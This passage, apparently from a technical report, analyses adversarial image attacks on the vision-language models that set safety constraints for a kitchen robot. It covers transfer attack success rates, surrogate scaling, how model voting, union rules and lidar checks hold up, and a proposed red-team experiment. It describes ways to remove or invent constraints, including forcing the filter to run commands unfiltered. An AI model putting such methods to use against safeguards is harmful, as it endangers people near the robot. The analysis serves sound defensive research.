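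*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how shared errors can affect voting. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weaker models in the vote, so the gap alone does not prove that the models share errors, but the 87% is hard to explain in any other way. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but in a legal exam nobody knows which one to believe. A robot can avoid this problem by enforcing every constraint that any model reports, although it then has to enforce every false one too.

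These tests use text, but the robot's case requires figures for images, and one can be calculated from the previous section. In İncidelen and colleagues' test, each of the six models read the shaded text in at most 1% of the full-sized images. Even if their successes fell on different images, all six failed on at least 94% of the images. Models from three companies therefore shared this blind spot, with no attacker involved.

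### What an attacker changes

All of these figures are averages over inputs that nobody chose for their effect on a model. Littlewood and colleagues call the probabilities with which inputs occur in use the demand profile, and they stress that a test predicts reliability only if its inputs follow that profile. An attacker's inputs don't follow it, so these averages don't predict reliability under attack.

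In the tea-towel example, an attacker who covers the laptop every time raises the joint failure rate of two models from 2.5% to 25% without changing either model. An attacker who can edit pixels isn't limited to the hard scenes that occur in a kitchen, and can search for a change δ that makes θ(*x* + δ) large. They cannot compute θ, because it describes all the models that developers might have built, but they can estimate it from a sample of models. In effect, the standard technique in the attacks of 2025 and 2026 does this by averaging over several public encoders.

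A favourable covariance does not stop the attacker either, because it is an average over scenes. The reading model and the text-blind detector together missed only 3% of the imagined scenes. But a false label on the bleach defeats both, so the 3% does not apply to that attack.

Independent failures would not protect the robot either. If every attack image were equally hard, the variance of θ would be zero and the failures of two randomly chosen models would be independent, but with θ = 0.97 both would still fail on 94% of the images. In practice, attack images do seem to differ in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues looked at examples of M-Attack-V2 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and observed that the successful ones tended to use neat target pictures with the subject in the centre. That is only an impression from examples, but if some target pictures work better on every model,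 the variance is positive and the joint success rate is higher than the product of the individual success rates.

### Two theorems about voting

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this problem from the defender's side in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well on the same task but may rely on different features. Defenders hope that an attack on one model will fail on another.

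When an attacker alters a set of inputs to deceive one model, any other model's error rate on that set can differ from the first model's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree. A backup that gives the same answers on attacked images therefore has the same weakness, however differently it works inside.

Measuring disagreement under every possible attack takes a lot of computation, so Hsu and colleagues used disagreement on ordinary inputs as a proxy. They attacked the best decision tree in each Rashomon set and tested the others on the attacked data. On four of six datasets, trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data also tended to resist the attack better (rank correlations above 0.7). The link was weaker on the other two, where some trees that agreed with the best tree on all the ordinary data still did well on the attacked data. This is some evidence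 that ordinary disagreement is a useful guide, but the trees were small and used tabular data about borrowers or defendants, which is very different from a photograph of a counter.

Their theorems concern a majority vote among *k* models, where *k* is odd. Suppose the attack deceives each model on at most a share *p* of inputs, with *p* below one half. If the models fail independently, then

$$P(\text{majority deceived}) \le \Big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\Big)^{k}$$

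For *p* = 0.3 the bracket is about 0.917, so each additional model multiplies the bound by that amount. The bound falls to 0.015% with 101 models, but with three it is 77%, which is too loose to be useful because the exact figure is 21.6%. The theorem is about large groups, but a robot will have two or three models.

The second theorem drops independence and allows any two models' failures to have a correlation of up to ρ. The bound then depends on *v*, the largest variance that the share of deceived models can have:

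$$v = p(1-p)\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big),\qquad P(\text{majority deceived}) \le \frac{v}{v+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}$$

As *k* grows, (1 − ρ)/*k* vanishes but ρ remains, so the bound no longer approaches zero. For *p* = 0.3, it levels off at 34% if ρ = 0.1 and at 72% if ρ = 0.5. The exponential improvement therefore depends on independence, and even a mild correlation removes the guarantee.

An upper bound that levels off does not prove that the real failure rate does, but Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why it would. As more randomly chosen versions vote on input *x*, the share of wrong votes approaches θ(*x*), so a wrong majority becomes more certain on every input where θ(*x*) exceeds one half. For randomly chosen versions, *p*(1 − *p*)ρ equals Var θ, so the level at which Hsu and colleagues' bound settles depends only on the average and the variance of θ.

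Both theorems also need *p* to be below one half. Against many commercial models, 2026 attacks exceed that at the usual perturbation budget, so voting helps the attacker. If an attack independently deceives each model on 60% of images, it deceives a majority of three models on 65% and a majority of fifteen on 79%.

### Bounds on the joint success rate

How much can one learn from the rates that papers do publish? In their main test, Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6.1 Sol with 61% of images, on GPT-6 Astra with 60%, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 97%. A joint rate exists only if the same images went to all three models. The paper does not state this outright, but it describes one set of 100 image pairs and one setting of M-Attack-V2 for all the victims, so it is very likely. (For the older attacks in the comparison, they did use a separate setting for Claude.)

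If the successes were independent, the joint success rate would be 0.61 × 0.60 × 0.97, or 35.5%. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere from 18% to 60%.

At most 60 of the 100 images can deceive all three models, because only 60 deceive Astra.

For the lower limit, count the images that fail. Of the 100 images, 39 fail on Sol, 40 fail on Astra and 3 fail on Claude. If these are all different images, 82 fail on some model, which leaves 18 that deceive all three. If some images fail on more than one model, fewer than 82 drop out and more than 18 remain. For three models with success rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the general rule is

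$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3-2)\;\le\;P(\text{all three deceived})\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2,p_3)$$

A two-of-three majority does worse. The 100 images produced 61 + 60 + 97 = 218 successes in total. Let *m* be the number of images that deceive at least two models. Each of these accounts for at most three successes, and each of the other 100 − *m* images for at most one, so

$$218 \le 3m + (100-m)\quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge 59$$

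The attack therefore deceives a majority of the models on at least 59% of images, however correlated their failures are. Using only Astra would give 60%, so adding two more models lowers the rate by at most one percentage point. If the failures were independent, the majority would be wrong on 83% of images.

The same correlation can help one rule and hurt the other. When the joint rate, the share of images that deceive all three models, is at its minimum of 18%, every image deceives at least two models, so the majority is always wrong. When the majority's error rate is at its minimum of 59%, nearly every image that deceives Astra or Sol deceives all three models, and the joint rate is also 59%.

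The calculation can be repeated for models from three developers. The rates in the second row below come from Zhao and colleagues' larger test, and those in the third come from Jia and colleagues' test of IAU-FOA, which used a stricter threshold for success. All figures are percentages of images.

| Models | Image pairs | Success rate on each | All three deceived, possible range | All three deceived, if independent | Majority deceived, minimum | Majority deceived, if independent |
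|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 61, 60, 97 | 18–60 | 35.5 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 1,000 | 52, 88, 97 | 37–52 | 44 | 85 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,000 | 61, 76, 81 | 18–61 | 38 | 59 | 82 |

In the second group, the attack fails on Gemini for 12% of images and on Grok for 3%, so at least 85% of images deceive both. These two models form a majority, so Sol's vote cannot change the result for those images.

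The lower limits are sensitive to sampling error because they add up the errors of three rates. Other tables in the same paper, with the same stated settings, give rates of 68% or 69% for Astra and 64% or 69% for Sol. Those rates would raise the lower limit for the first group to between 29% and 35%. With the rates from 1,000 pairs, 53% and 52%, that limit drops to 2% if Claude's rate stays at 97%. The upper limit varies less, from 52% to 69%.

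Where the joint rate falls in this range is a matter of judgement. Sol and Astra come from the same developer and may share an encoder. If every image that deceives Astra also deceives Sol, the joint rate in the first group is at least 57%, and adding Claude and Sol to Astra stops almost no further attacks. The evidence on shared encoders and easy targets also suggests a higher joint rate, so it is probably above the product. But the published figures don't rule out a joint rate of 18%, at which Claude and Sol would have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that deceived Astra.

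Papers on transfer attacks should therefore publish joint rates, meaning how often the same image deceives several models. This would take little work, because the researchers already have each image's outcome. With three victim models, there are eight possible outcomes, depending on which models the image deceived. Zhao and colleagues give only the separate rates, which leave the joint rate anywhere from 18% to 60%. The eight counts would reduce that range to one number.

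Measuring how often the models fail together on adversarial images would take few images. When a single model fails on more than half of them, 100 images are enough to tell a joint failure rate of 35% from one of 57%. By contrast, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that almost never fails, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

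## Combining several models, and what that costs an attacker

Suppose the kitchen robot sends each camera image to three LVLMs from different developers, and each model returns a list of constraints. The safety filter needs a single list, so an engineer must choose a *combining rule*. Under a *union* rule, the filter enforces every constraint that at least one model reports. Under a *majority* rule, it enforces those that more than half report, and under *unanimity*, only those that all report. Under *stop on disagreement*, the robot moves only while the lists match.

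### The four rules in the kitchen

An altered image makes model A label the laptop as a tray, while models B and C still identify it correctly. Under the union or majority rule, the filter keeps the robot's hand out of the column above the laptop. Under unanimity, A's error alone removes the constraint, and the robot carries the cup over the keyboard. If the rule is to stop on disagreement, the robot halts with the cup in its hand. If the image also makes B mislabel the laptop, the majority rule fails too, but union still protects the laptop because C identifies it.

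An attacker may prefer to add a false constraint. Suppose the image makes A detect a child's hand on an empty part of the counter. Under union, the robot avoids the empty spot, perhaps by a long detour. Under majority or unanimity, the filter ignores A's detection. If the rule is to stop on disagreement, the robot halts again.

| Rule, with three models | Models to deceive to remove a true constraint | Models to deceive to invent one |
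|---|---|---|
| Union | 3 | 1 |
| Majority | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 3 |
| Stop on disagreement | 3 (but deceiving 1 halts the robot) | 3 (but deceiving 1 halts the robot) |

Union, majority and unanimity all enforce a constraint if at least *k* of *n* models report it, and differ only in the value of *k*. An attacker has to deceive *n* − *k* + 1 models to remove a constraint and *k* models to invent one. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so changing *k* to raise one lowers the other by the same amount.

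Of the four rules, only union keeps the constraint in force and lets the robot keep working when just one model isn't fooled. No rule helps if all the models make the same mistake, as they probably would if the bleach had a false label.

Every rule except union also needs software to recognise equivalent constraints. One model may output "not above the laptop" and another "keep liquids away from electronics". Brunke and colleagues' fixed set of relations would make this matching easy. An engineer could use a language model to match free-form answers, but then the constraints that are kept would again depend on a single model. Under union, the filter can enforce both versions without comparing them.

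### The price of enforcing every constraint

Suppose each of five models invents a constraint on 2% of ordinary frames. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.02)^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

CORE's model answers roughly once every four seconds, or ten times in a 40-second errand. If errors were also independent from one answer to the next, a single model would invent a constraint at least once in 18% of errands, and the group of five would in 64%. Real errors probably persist from frame to frame, because the same shadow keeps looking like a hand, so they would affect fewer errands but last longer. Many invented constraints would also lie too far from the robot's path to affect it.

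The 9.6% figure assumes that the five models make errors independently. The rate is 2% if their false constraints always occur on the same frames and 10% if they never overlap. Models that make the same mistakes cause fewer needless detours, but they also tend to miss the same hazards. An engineer who picks very different models to protect the laptop can expect a rate near the upper end.

A union of good models may rarely refuse safe tasks. In Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' test with the fixed toolset, GPT-6 refused none of the safe tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 1.6%. A union of the three would refuse between 1.6% and 2.4% of them, and miss at most 3.8% of the hazards, which is GPT-6's own rate. But a weak model can make a union refuse many more safe tasks, because the union refuses at least as often as its most cautious member. Adding GPT-4o with a plain prompt,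 for instance, would make it refuse most of them.

Invented constraints can also be dangerous. Each one shrinks the set of commands that the filter allows, and enough of them can leave no command at all. Agarwal and Raghunathan's program then executes the original command unfiltered. An attacker who invented constraints all around the robot could switch off the real ones, and adding models under a union rule makes this easier. A filter that takes constraints from several sources needs a safer response when no command satisfies them all.

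The robot can query the models at the same time, so it waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Still, if each of five models independently has a 95% chance of answering on time, all five do so only 77% of the time. The robot also has to treat a missing answer as a disagreement. If it took a missing answer to mean "no constraints", an intruder on the network could remove a model's protection by blocking its replies.

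### When the models disagree

Stopping is safe for a robot arm holding an upright cup over an empty counter, but not for a drone in the air. It is better for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil to put the pan down than to stop while holding it.

A graded response would probably work better, although none of the robot studies described so far tested one. While the models disagree, the robot could slow down and obey every constraint that any of them lists, if that leaves a path. Otherwise, it could set the cup down at a place it chose before the errand and ask a person. It should also need more evidence to drop a constraint than to add one. If all three models identified an object as a laptop a minute ago and one now identifies it as a tray, the old constraint should stay until a person confirms the change. This would not help if the attack was in place from the first image.

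If an image deceives two of three models, their disagreement leaves a record that a single model would not, and the owner or manufacturer can inspect it.

### What an attacker has to spend

*Attack cost* is the models, computation, queries and access an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, plus the risk of being noticed. Adding a model does not raise most of these components by much, although the case for redundancy depends on each added model raising attack cost a lot.

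The attacker does not need a new surrogate for each new victim. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*One Attack to Fool Them All*, 2026) prepared images using three public CLIP models as surrogates and tested them on 24 vision-language models. Their method, O-Attack, aligns the last several layers of the surrogates instead of only the final output. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, judged by the usual captioning test, its success rate averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models and 81.7% on the 14 others. The lowest rate was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0. Gemma 3, the family to which CORE's model belongs, resisted Yuan and colleagues' attack unusually well, but O-Attack succeeded on it in 71.4% of attempts.

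These rates may be slightly high, because Nie and colleagues' set-up seems to be easier for the attacker. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 46.5% of attempts in their test, compared with 37% to 38% in three other groups' tests.

The best surrogates depend on the model being attacked. Zhao and colleagues found that the best pair for Claude 3.7 was not the best for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5, and that attacks transfer least easily between encoders that divide the picture into patches of different sizes. They could not test every combination, so they used a heuristic to choose four surrogates with varied patch sizes. A defender who varies the encoders therefore makes the attacker do some extra research, but only once, and the results are now public.

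An attacker needs little computation. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, regardless of how many victims see the image. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a method that limits the time and memory added by extra surrogates by using only some of them at each step. With image classifiers, it cut the time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and the memory from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes, while the average success rate fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%.

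A few queries can make a transfer attack much more reliable. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attacker who adjusts the weights of 20 surrogate models according to the victim model's answers. A successful targeted attack took about three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods. If the robot uses commercial models, the attacker can query them from their own account, where the robot's owner won't see it. Each added model multiplies the number of queries needed, perhaps from three to nine. Keeping the choice of models secret would make the attack harder, but an attacker could guess, since only a few companies sell the strongest ones.

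Adding models does not change the access an attacker needs. Somebody who can put a note on the laptop shows it to every model, and an intruder on the robot's network connection can alter the image before the robot's software copies it to three servers. Extra cameras would help more than extra models, because if each model received a picture from a different angle, the intruder would have to alter several images consistently.

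Adding models most clearly raises the attacker's risk of being noticed. If the attack fools only some of the models, their lists disagree and the robot can alert its owner. An attacker who can't test in advance may get only one attempt.

### How much more an attack on three models costs

O-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 with 77.2% of images, on Claude 4.6 with 81.6% and on Gemini 3.1 with 80.9%. If all three received the same images, the bounds from the previous section imply that between 40% and 77% of the images succeeded on all three. An attacker who prepares one image after another until one works would need roughly 1.3 images on average against GPT-5.4 alone, and at most 2.5 against all three. Preparing them would take about five minutes of computing for GPT-5.4 alone and at most about ten for all three, plus a handful of trial queries. Adding the other two models would therefore have increased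 the attacker's work by a factor of at most 1.9.

Applying the same method to Jia and colleagues' lower rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gives a factor of at most 3.4. Both estimates assume that retrying on the same kitchen photograph is as likely to succeed as trying a new one, which is optimistic for the attacker if attempts on some photographs always fail. Both also rely on the captioning test, which does not measure whether a constraint disappears.

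Using several models could help much more against subtle alterations. At a budget of 8/255, O-Attack succeeded on the same three models in 52%, 40% and 53% of attempts. If the models failed independently, an image would fool all three 11% of the time, though the published figures are consistent with any rate from zero to 40%. At 11%, the attacker might need about nine images, compared with two for a single model, or a more visible alteration.

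A union rule makes it easier for an attacker to invent constraints, because an image needs to work on only one of the three models. At 16/255, the attack succeeds at least 81.6% of the time, and 99% of the time if the models fail independently.

### The scaling law for surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured what additional surrogates give an attacker. They collected 64 image classifiers as surrogates and seven others as victims. Then they altered 100 photographs so that the classifiers would label them as one of five targets, such as "cat" or "ship", with a budget of 8/255. They repeated this with random groups of one to 64 surrogates. The average success rate fitted the formula

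$$\text{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where *T* is the number of surrogates. Since log 1 = 0, *C* is the success rate with a single surrogate. The constant α, which has nothing to do with the α in the safety filter, measures how quickly the rate rises. It depends on the victim's architecture and on the target.

Each doubling of the number of surrogate models, *T*, adds α log 2 to the attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time with one surrogate and gains ten percentage points per doubling, it reaches 30% with two surrogates, 40% with four and 80% with 64. The attacker needs one more surrogate to get from 20% to 30%, but 32 more to get from 70% to 80%.

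The formula was fitted to data, not derived from a theorem. Liu and colleagues do prove that an image prepared on *T* surrogates falls short of the image that would work best on average across all models by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. But the proof assumes that the surrogates are random draws from the population of models, and they acknowledge that public classifiers trained on the same dataset are not. Their reported fitting errors imply that the formula is typically off by five to six percentage points. With few surrogates, the success rate varied a lot with the choice of models. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%. In untargeted tests, they had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend before the rate levelled off.

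Adding surrogate models helps an attacker only if the attack method can reconcile their gradients. Liu and colleagues found that with a simple averaging method, the gradients of many surrogates increasingly cancelled out until the optimisation stalled. The linear trend appeared only with methods designed to reduce such conflicts.

For a defender, the law has an encouraging side. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success rate by Δ at every *T*. To get back to the old rate, the attacker has to multiply the number of surrogates by

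$$e^{\Delta/\alpha}$$

In the example with ten points per doubling, a defence worth 30 points forces the attacker to use eight times as many surrogates. The number needed grows exponentially with the strength of the defence, but the starting cost is almost nothing because the surrogates are free and the computation takes minutes. A shortage of good encoders that differ enough from each other could stop the attacker.

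The law also describes one victim model at a time. It doesn't give the rate at which an image deceives several models together, so we can't use it to estimate how much protection a second model on the robot would add.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to commercial models with 12 CLIP surrogates. In the looser of their two tests, an attack counted as a success if the victim's description mentioned the target at all. With a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 99% of cases and a car in 52%. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 91% and 42%. These figures are two years old, and developers have since replaced the models. Like the captioning test, this test can count a description that still mentions the laptop as a success, so it better measures how often an attacker could invent a constraint than how often they could remove one.

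Later results show the same diminishing returns, but a much higher success rate with one surrogate. In Nie and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded on average in 60.0% of attempts with one surrogate, 70.3% or 74.9% with two, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four, a gain of roughly 11 points per doubling. The evidence for the fourth surrogate is weak, because its rates on the six models are all whole percentages, which suggests a test with only 100 images. M-Attack, an older method from 2025, succeeded in 39.7% of attempts on the same models with the same three surrogates, so O-Attack did better with one surrogate than M-Attack did with three. Qian and Kang's shopping-agent attack fits the formula poorly, since nearly all its gain came with the second surrogate.

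The clearest evidence that deceiving several models together can be harder than deceiving one comes from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which describes an attack that makes software agents select a particular item on a screen. Optimising the image on three open models took three times as many steps as optimising it on one, and lowered the success rate on each of them, by five to seven points for Qwen3-VL and more than 20 points for Kimi-VL. The images had almost no effect on commercial models. However, the attack steers a choice, so it may be closer to a jailbreak than to making a model see a tray, which would explain why it transferred badly.

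### Models trained to fail differently

A developer could train the models to differ so that they are less likely to share weaknesses. Pang and colleagues (2019) trained a group of classifiers to spread the probability they give to wrong answers differently from one another. Adversarial images transfer more easily between models whose gradients point in similar directions, so Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a training penalty that grows with the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of models.

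They tested groups of five small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker knew the network design and the training data, but not the trained weights. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for one group, made up of small residual networks. The attack columns show accuracy under the most successful of five attacks.

| Training of the five models | Ordinary images | Attack, ε = 0.03 | Attack, ε = 0.09 |
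|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Diversity training | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Training on adversarial images | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

Five models with standard training gave almost no protection, even at the smaller budget of about 8/255. Diversity training helped a lot at that budget but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by five points, and most of the gain disappeared when the budget tripled. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so two models can have different gradients at the original image and still both be fooled by the same larger change. TRS (Yang et al., 2021) therefore also trains the models so that their gradients change smoothly. Training on adversarial images worked better than diversity training at both budgets and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only one point. Hardening each model may be more worthwhile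 than making the models differ, although doing both worked best.

Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test an attacker who had full access to the models, or one who knew about the diversity training and prepared for it. They suggested that diverse groups of models might also make better surrogates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies this idea. It compares the gradients of candidate object detectors, using much the same measure that Kariyappa and Qureshi devised for defence, and picks the most dissimilar ones as surrogates.

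In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack for it. In 2017, He and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers could still defeat combinations of several weak defences with small changes to the image. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, including Pang and colleagues' diverse groups of models. A defence tested only against existing attacks can therefore look much stronger than it is.

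A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every attack within the budget. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) calculated the number of inputs for which no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could deceive a whole group of models, even if the attacker had full access to all of them. They used small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and trained each network in a group to resist attacks on particular digits, so the networks differed by design.

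| Group | Certified inputs (%) | Ordinary inputs rejected (%) | Ordinary inputs wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, robust on all digits | 72.7 | – | 5.0 |
| Two models | 74.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Five models | 84.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Ten models | 85.4 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

Jonas and Evans call the rule in this table "unanimity", but it rejects any input on which the models differ, so it corresponds to "stop on disagreement". Going from one model to five certified 11 more inputs in a hundred, and going to ten added only about one more. Rejections kept rising as the group grew, even though the task was reading digits, which is far easier than listing the hazards in a kitchen.

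Jonas and Evans could certify almost nothing with a majority rule among five models. Their method had to certify at least three models separately on the same input, so this result does not prove that majorities are weak. Averaging the models' numerical scores gives a separate guarantee. If the average favours the right answer over a wrong one, at least one model must do so too, so the models cannot all choose that wrong answer. A robot that gets lists of words from commercial LVLMs has no scores to average. Jonas and Evans also state that their methods cannot yet handle more than tiny models.

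### Several current models as a defence

Recent work on protecting vision-language models concentrates on improving one model. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) divides defences into those that change the training, those that adapt the model while it is in use, and those that alter the input or the numbers computed from it. None of these categories covers combining several models.

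*VALD* (2026) comes closest. The defence first checks whether an image looks suspicious. If it does, a single model describes several transformed copies of the image, and the system keeps the details on which the descriptions agree. The redundancy therefore comes from multiple images rather than multiple models. Its developers acknowledge that the method can accept an error that appears in every copy. Another option is to harden the encoder by training it on adversarial images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with such encoders were 10% to 12% more accurate than their closest counterparts under an attack prepared on five vision models with a budget of 16/255. The test used only 100 images.

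Nie and colleagues did not test a group of models, but one of their experiments allows a calculation about a union rule for safety judgements. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures of violence, illegal activity, and sexual or shocking content were unsafe. GPT-5.5 judged 76.3% of the unaltered pictures unsafe, and Claude 65.7%. After O-Attack altered the pictures, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%.

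If both models received the same pictures, as the method implies, flagging a picture whenever either model did would have caught at least 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and at most 10.1% of the altered ones. The upper limit is the sum of the two detection rates, so it holds however the errors overlap. Adding a second model from another company would have caught at most one more altered picture in a hundred. Content moderation differs from listing a kitchen's hazards, but it is closer to the robot's task than captioning is, because the attack succeeds only when a warning disappears.

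None of the robot studies described so far tests whether asking several models protects a robot's constraints under attack.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would start with several hundred photographs of rooms for which people have agreed on the correct constraints, including some rooms that need none. Three or four LVLMs from different developers would each list the constraints, using the robot's prompt. The researchers would then repeat this with images altered to hide one object while keeping the rest of the room believable, with misleading notes, and with images meant to make the models list a constraint that doesn't apply.

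They should record every model's answer to every image so that they can calculate the results of all four combining rules, the joint success rates, and the share of ordinary scenes in which the robot would stop or take a detour. With 400 photographs, the margin of error would be at most five percentage points.

The attackers should be a separate team that knows the models and the rule for combining them. They would work under several fixed limits on computing time and trial queries, so that their success against each defence can be plotted against those limits. Each defence should be compared with the best single model and with a single hardened model, because a manufacturer could spend the same money on either. A smaller test should use a real robot with printed images and notes in front of its camera.

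The value of redundancy depends on how much more computing attackers need to remove a constraint as often as they could with one model. The captioning results suggest a factor between one and three or four for strong alterations, which would hardly justify the extra stops and delays. A factor of ten or more would support redundancy, provided that it also held for misleading text, which needs almost no computing.

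## What lidar and other physical sensors can check

An altered image can fool every vision-language model on a robot, but it does not change the lidar's measurements. The models and the lidar therefore tend to fail on different inputs, which is the favourable case in Littlewood and Miller's formula. However, most semantic constraints depend on properties that distance measurements do not reveal.

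### A measurement and its interpretation

A lidar times the echoes of its pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. A program can apply a fixed rule to these points, such as "stop if something solid is within half a metre". Let $r_i$ be the distance measured by beam *i*, *Z* the set of beams that point where the robot is about to move, and *d* the stopping distance. The robot stops if

$$\#\{\,i\in Z : r_i<d\,\}\;\ge\;k$$

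where *k* is a small number that prevents a stray echo from halting the robot. This raw occupancy rule has no trained weights for an attacker to exploit. False extra points can only make the robot stop needlessly. To cause a collision, an attacker has to leave fewer than *k* of the real echoes.

A lidar *object detector* uses the same points as the rule, but it is a neural network trained on labeled scans, and it can miss an object that returned many echoes. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, drove a car with a high-end lidar around an ordinary 75-centimetre cube, and the detector detected the cube in only 84 of 99 scans. A "lidar check" may mean either the rule or the detector, and only the rule avoids the weaknesses of learned models.

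Self-driving cars need detectors because they move fast. A vehicle with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a* needs a stopping distance of at least

$$d \;\ge\; v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that travels at 30 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. At that range and beyond, the road surface, spray and overhanging branches also return lidar echoes, and the car has to identify the ones that matter. A robot's hand that moves at half a metre per second, reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 18 centimetres. A simple distance rule is much more practical at that range.

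### Which sensor can confirm which constraint

A robot can carry other sensors too, and what each one can confirm depends on what it physically measures. A depth camera gives a distance for every pixel, a radar times the echoes of radio waves, a thermal camera measures heat radiation, and a force sensor in the wrist detects weight and contact.

| What the constraint depends on | Lidar | Depth camera | Radar | Thermal camera | Force sensor |
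|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied space | yes | yes, at short range | coarsely | no | only on contact |
| Heat | no | no | no | yes, except shiny metal | no |
| Weight | no | no | no | no | yes, once lifted |
| Presence of a transparent object | unreliable | unreliable | sometimes | sometimes | only on contact |
| Identity of the contents | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ownership | no | no | no | no | no |

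A thermal camera may detect a glass pane that lidar beams pass through, because ordinary glass blocks the heat radiation that most thermal cameras measure. For the pane to show up, it must differ in temperature from its surroundings or reflect something warm. A robot can only learn who owns an object from a person or a record, because physical sensors can't detect ownership.

For heat, a fixed rule can replace the vision-language model's judgment. The robot can keep plastic away from anything that the thermal camera measures above 60 °C. The rule can miss hot polished steel, which emits only about a tenth as much heat radiation as a matt black surface and mostly reflects the room. By the standard radiation law, a thermal camera that does not correct for this would measure a polished pan at 200 °C as 50 to 60 °C. Cast iron and enamel do not have this problem.

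### What the sensors add in the kitchen

If an altered image makes the vision-language model report that a counter is empty when an open laptop is on it, the lidar still detects the laptop's screen well above the counter. A program can compare the model's report with the lidar reading and stop the robot, or mark the space as occupied. The attacker cannot prevent this by improving the image, because the lidar doesn't use it.

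Now suppose the image makes the model mistake the laptop for a tray. The lidar detects a thin object on the counter, which is consistent with a tray. Even an open screen might pass for a propped-up tray or a cookbook. The lidar check therefore doesn't stop the robot from carrying the cup over the keyboard. A lidar catches attacks that hide an object from the model but not attacks that change its label, so an attacker who knows about the lidar will make the model mislabel the laptop.

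The bleach is harder still to check, because the bottle is solid, at room temperature, and the same shape as many others. A litre of household bleach weighs perhaps 5 to 10% more than a litre of water, but the force sensor cannot use this difference unless the fill level is known. A false label is therefore consistent with all the sensor readings. A household could put machine-readable tags on dangerous containers, or forbid the robot to bring anything from the cupboard under the sink near food. Neither measure depends on a model, but someone with access to the kitchen could move the tag or the bottle.

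Geometry can protect the laptop if the robot follows a more cautious rule and carries an open cup only over bare counter. A program could put the kind of column that Brunke and colleagues use over everything that rises above the counter, without identifying the objects. Renaming the laptop would then not affect its column.

On a crowded counter, this rule may leave the robot no path. Pouring water into a pan requires an exception, and if a vision-language model grants the exceptions, the attacker can target that decision instead. A common robot lidar has an error of about 3 centimetres, more than the thickness of a closed laptop, so the robot would need a depth camera at close range for thin objects. None of the robot studies described so far tests such a rule under attack.

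### Glass, mirrors and dark surfaces

Lidar can also miss glass objects when there is no attacker. A pane of ordinary glass reflects only about 4% of the light at each of its two surfaces when a pulse hits it head-on, and most of the rest passes through. The glass reflects light like a mirror, so the reflected light returns to the sensor only if the beam is nearly perpendicular to the pane. At other angles, the lidar measures the distance to the wall behind the pane and records the space in between as free. A glass vase or oven door can therefore be missing from the map.

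A mirror is more misleading because it reflects the pulse onto another object, and the pulse returns by the same route. If the mirror is 1 metre away and the object is 1 metre from the mirror, the lidar places a point 2 metres away, behind the mirror, so the mirror looks like an open doorway in the lidar data.

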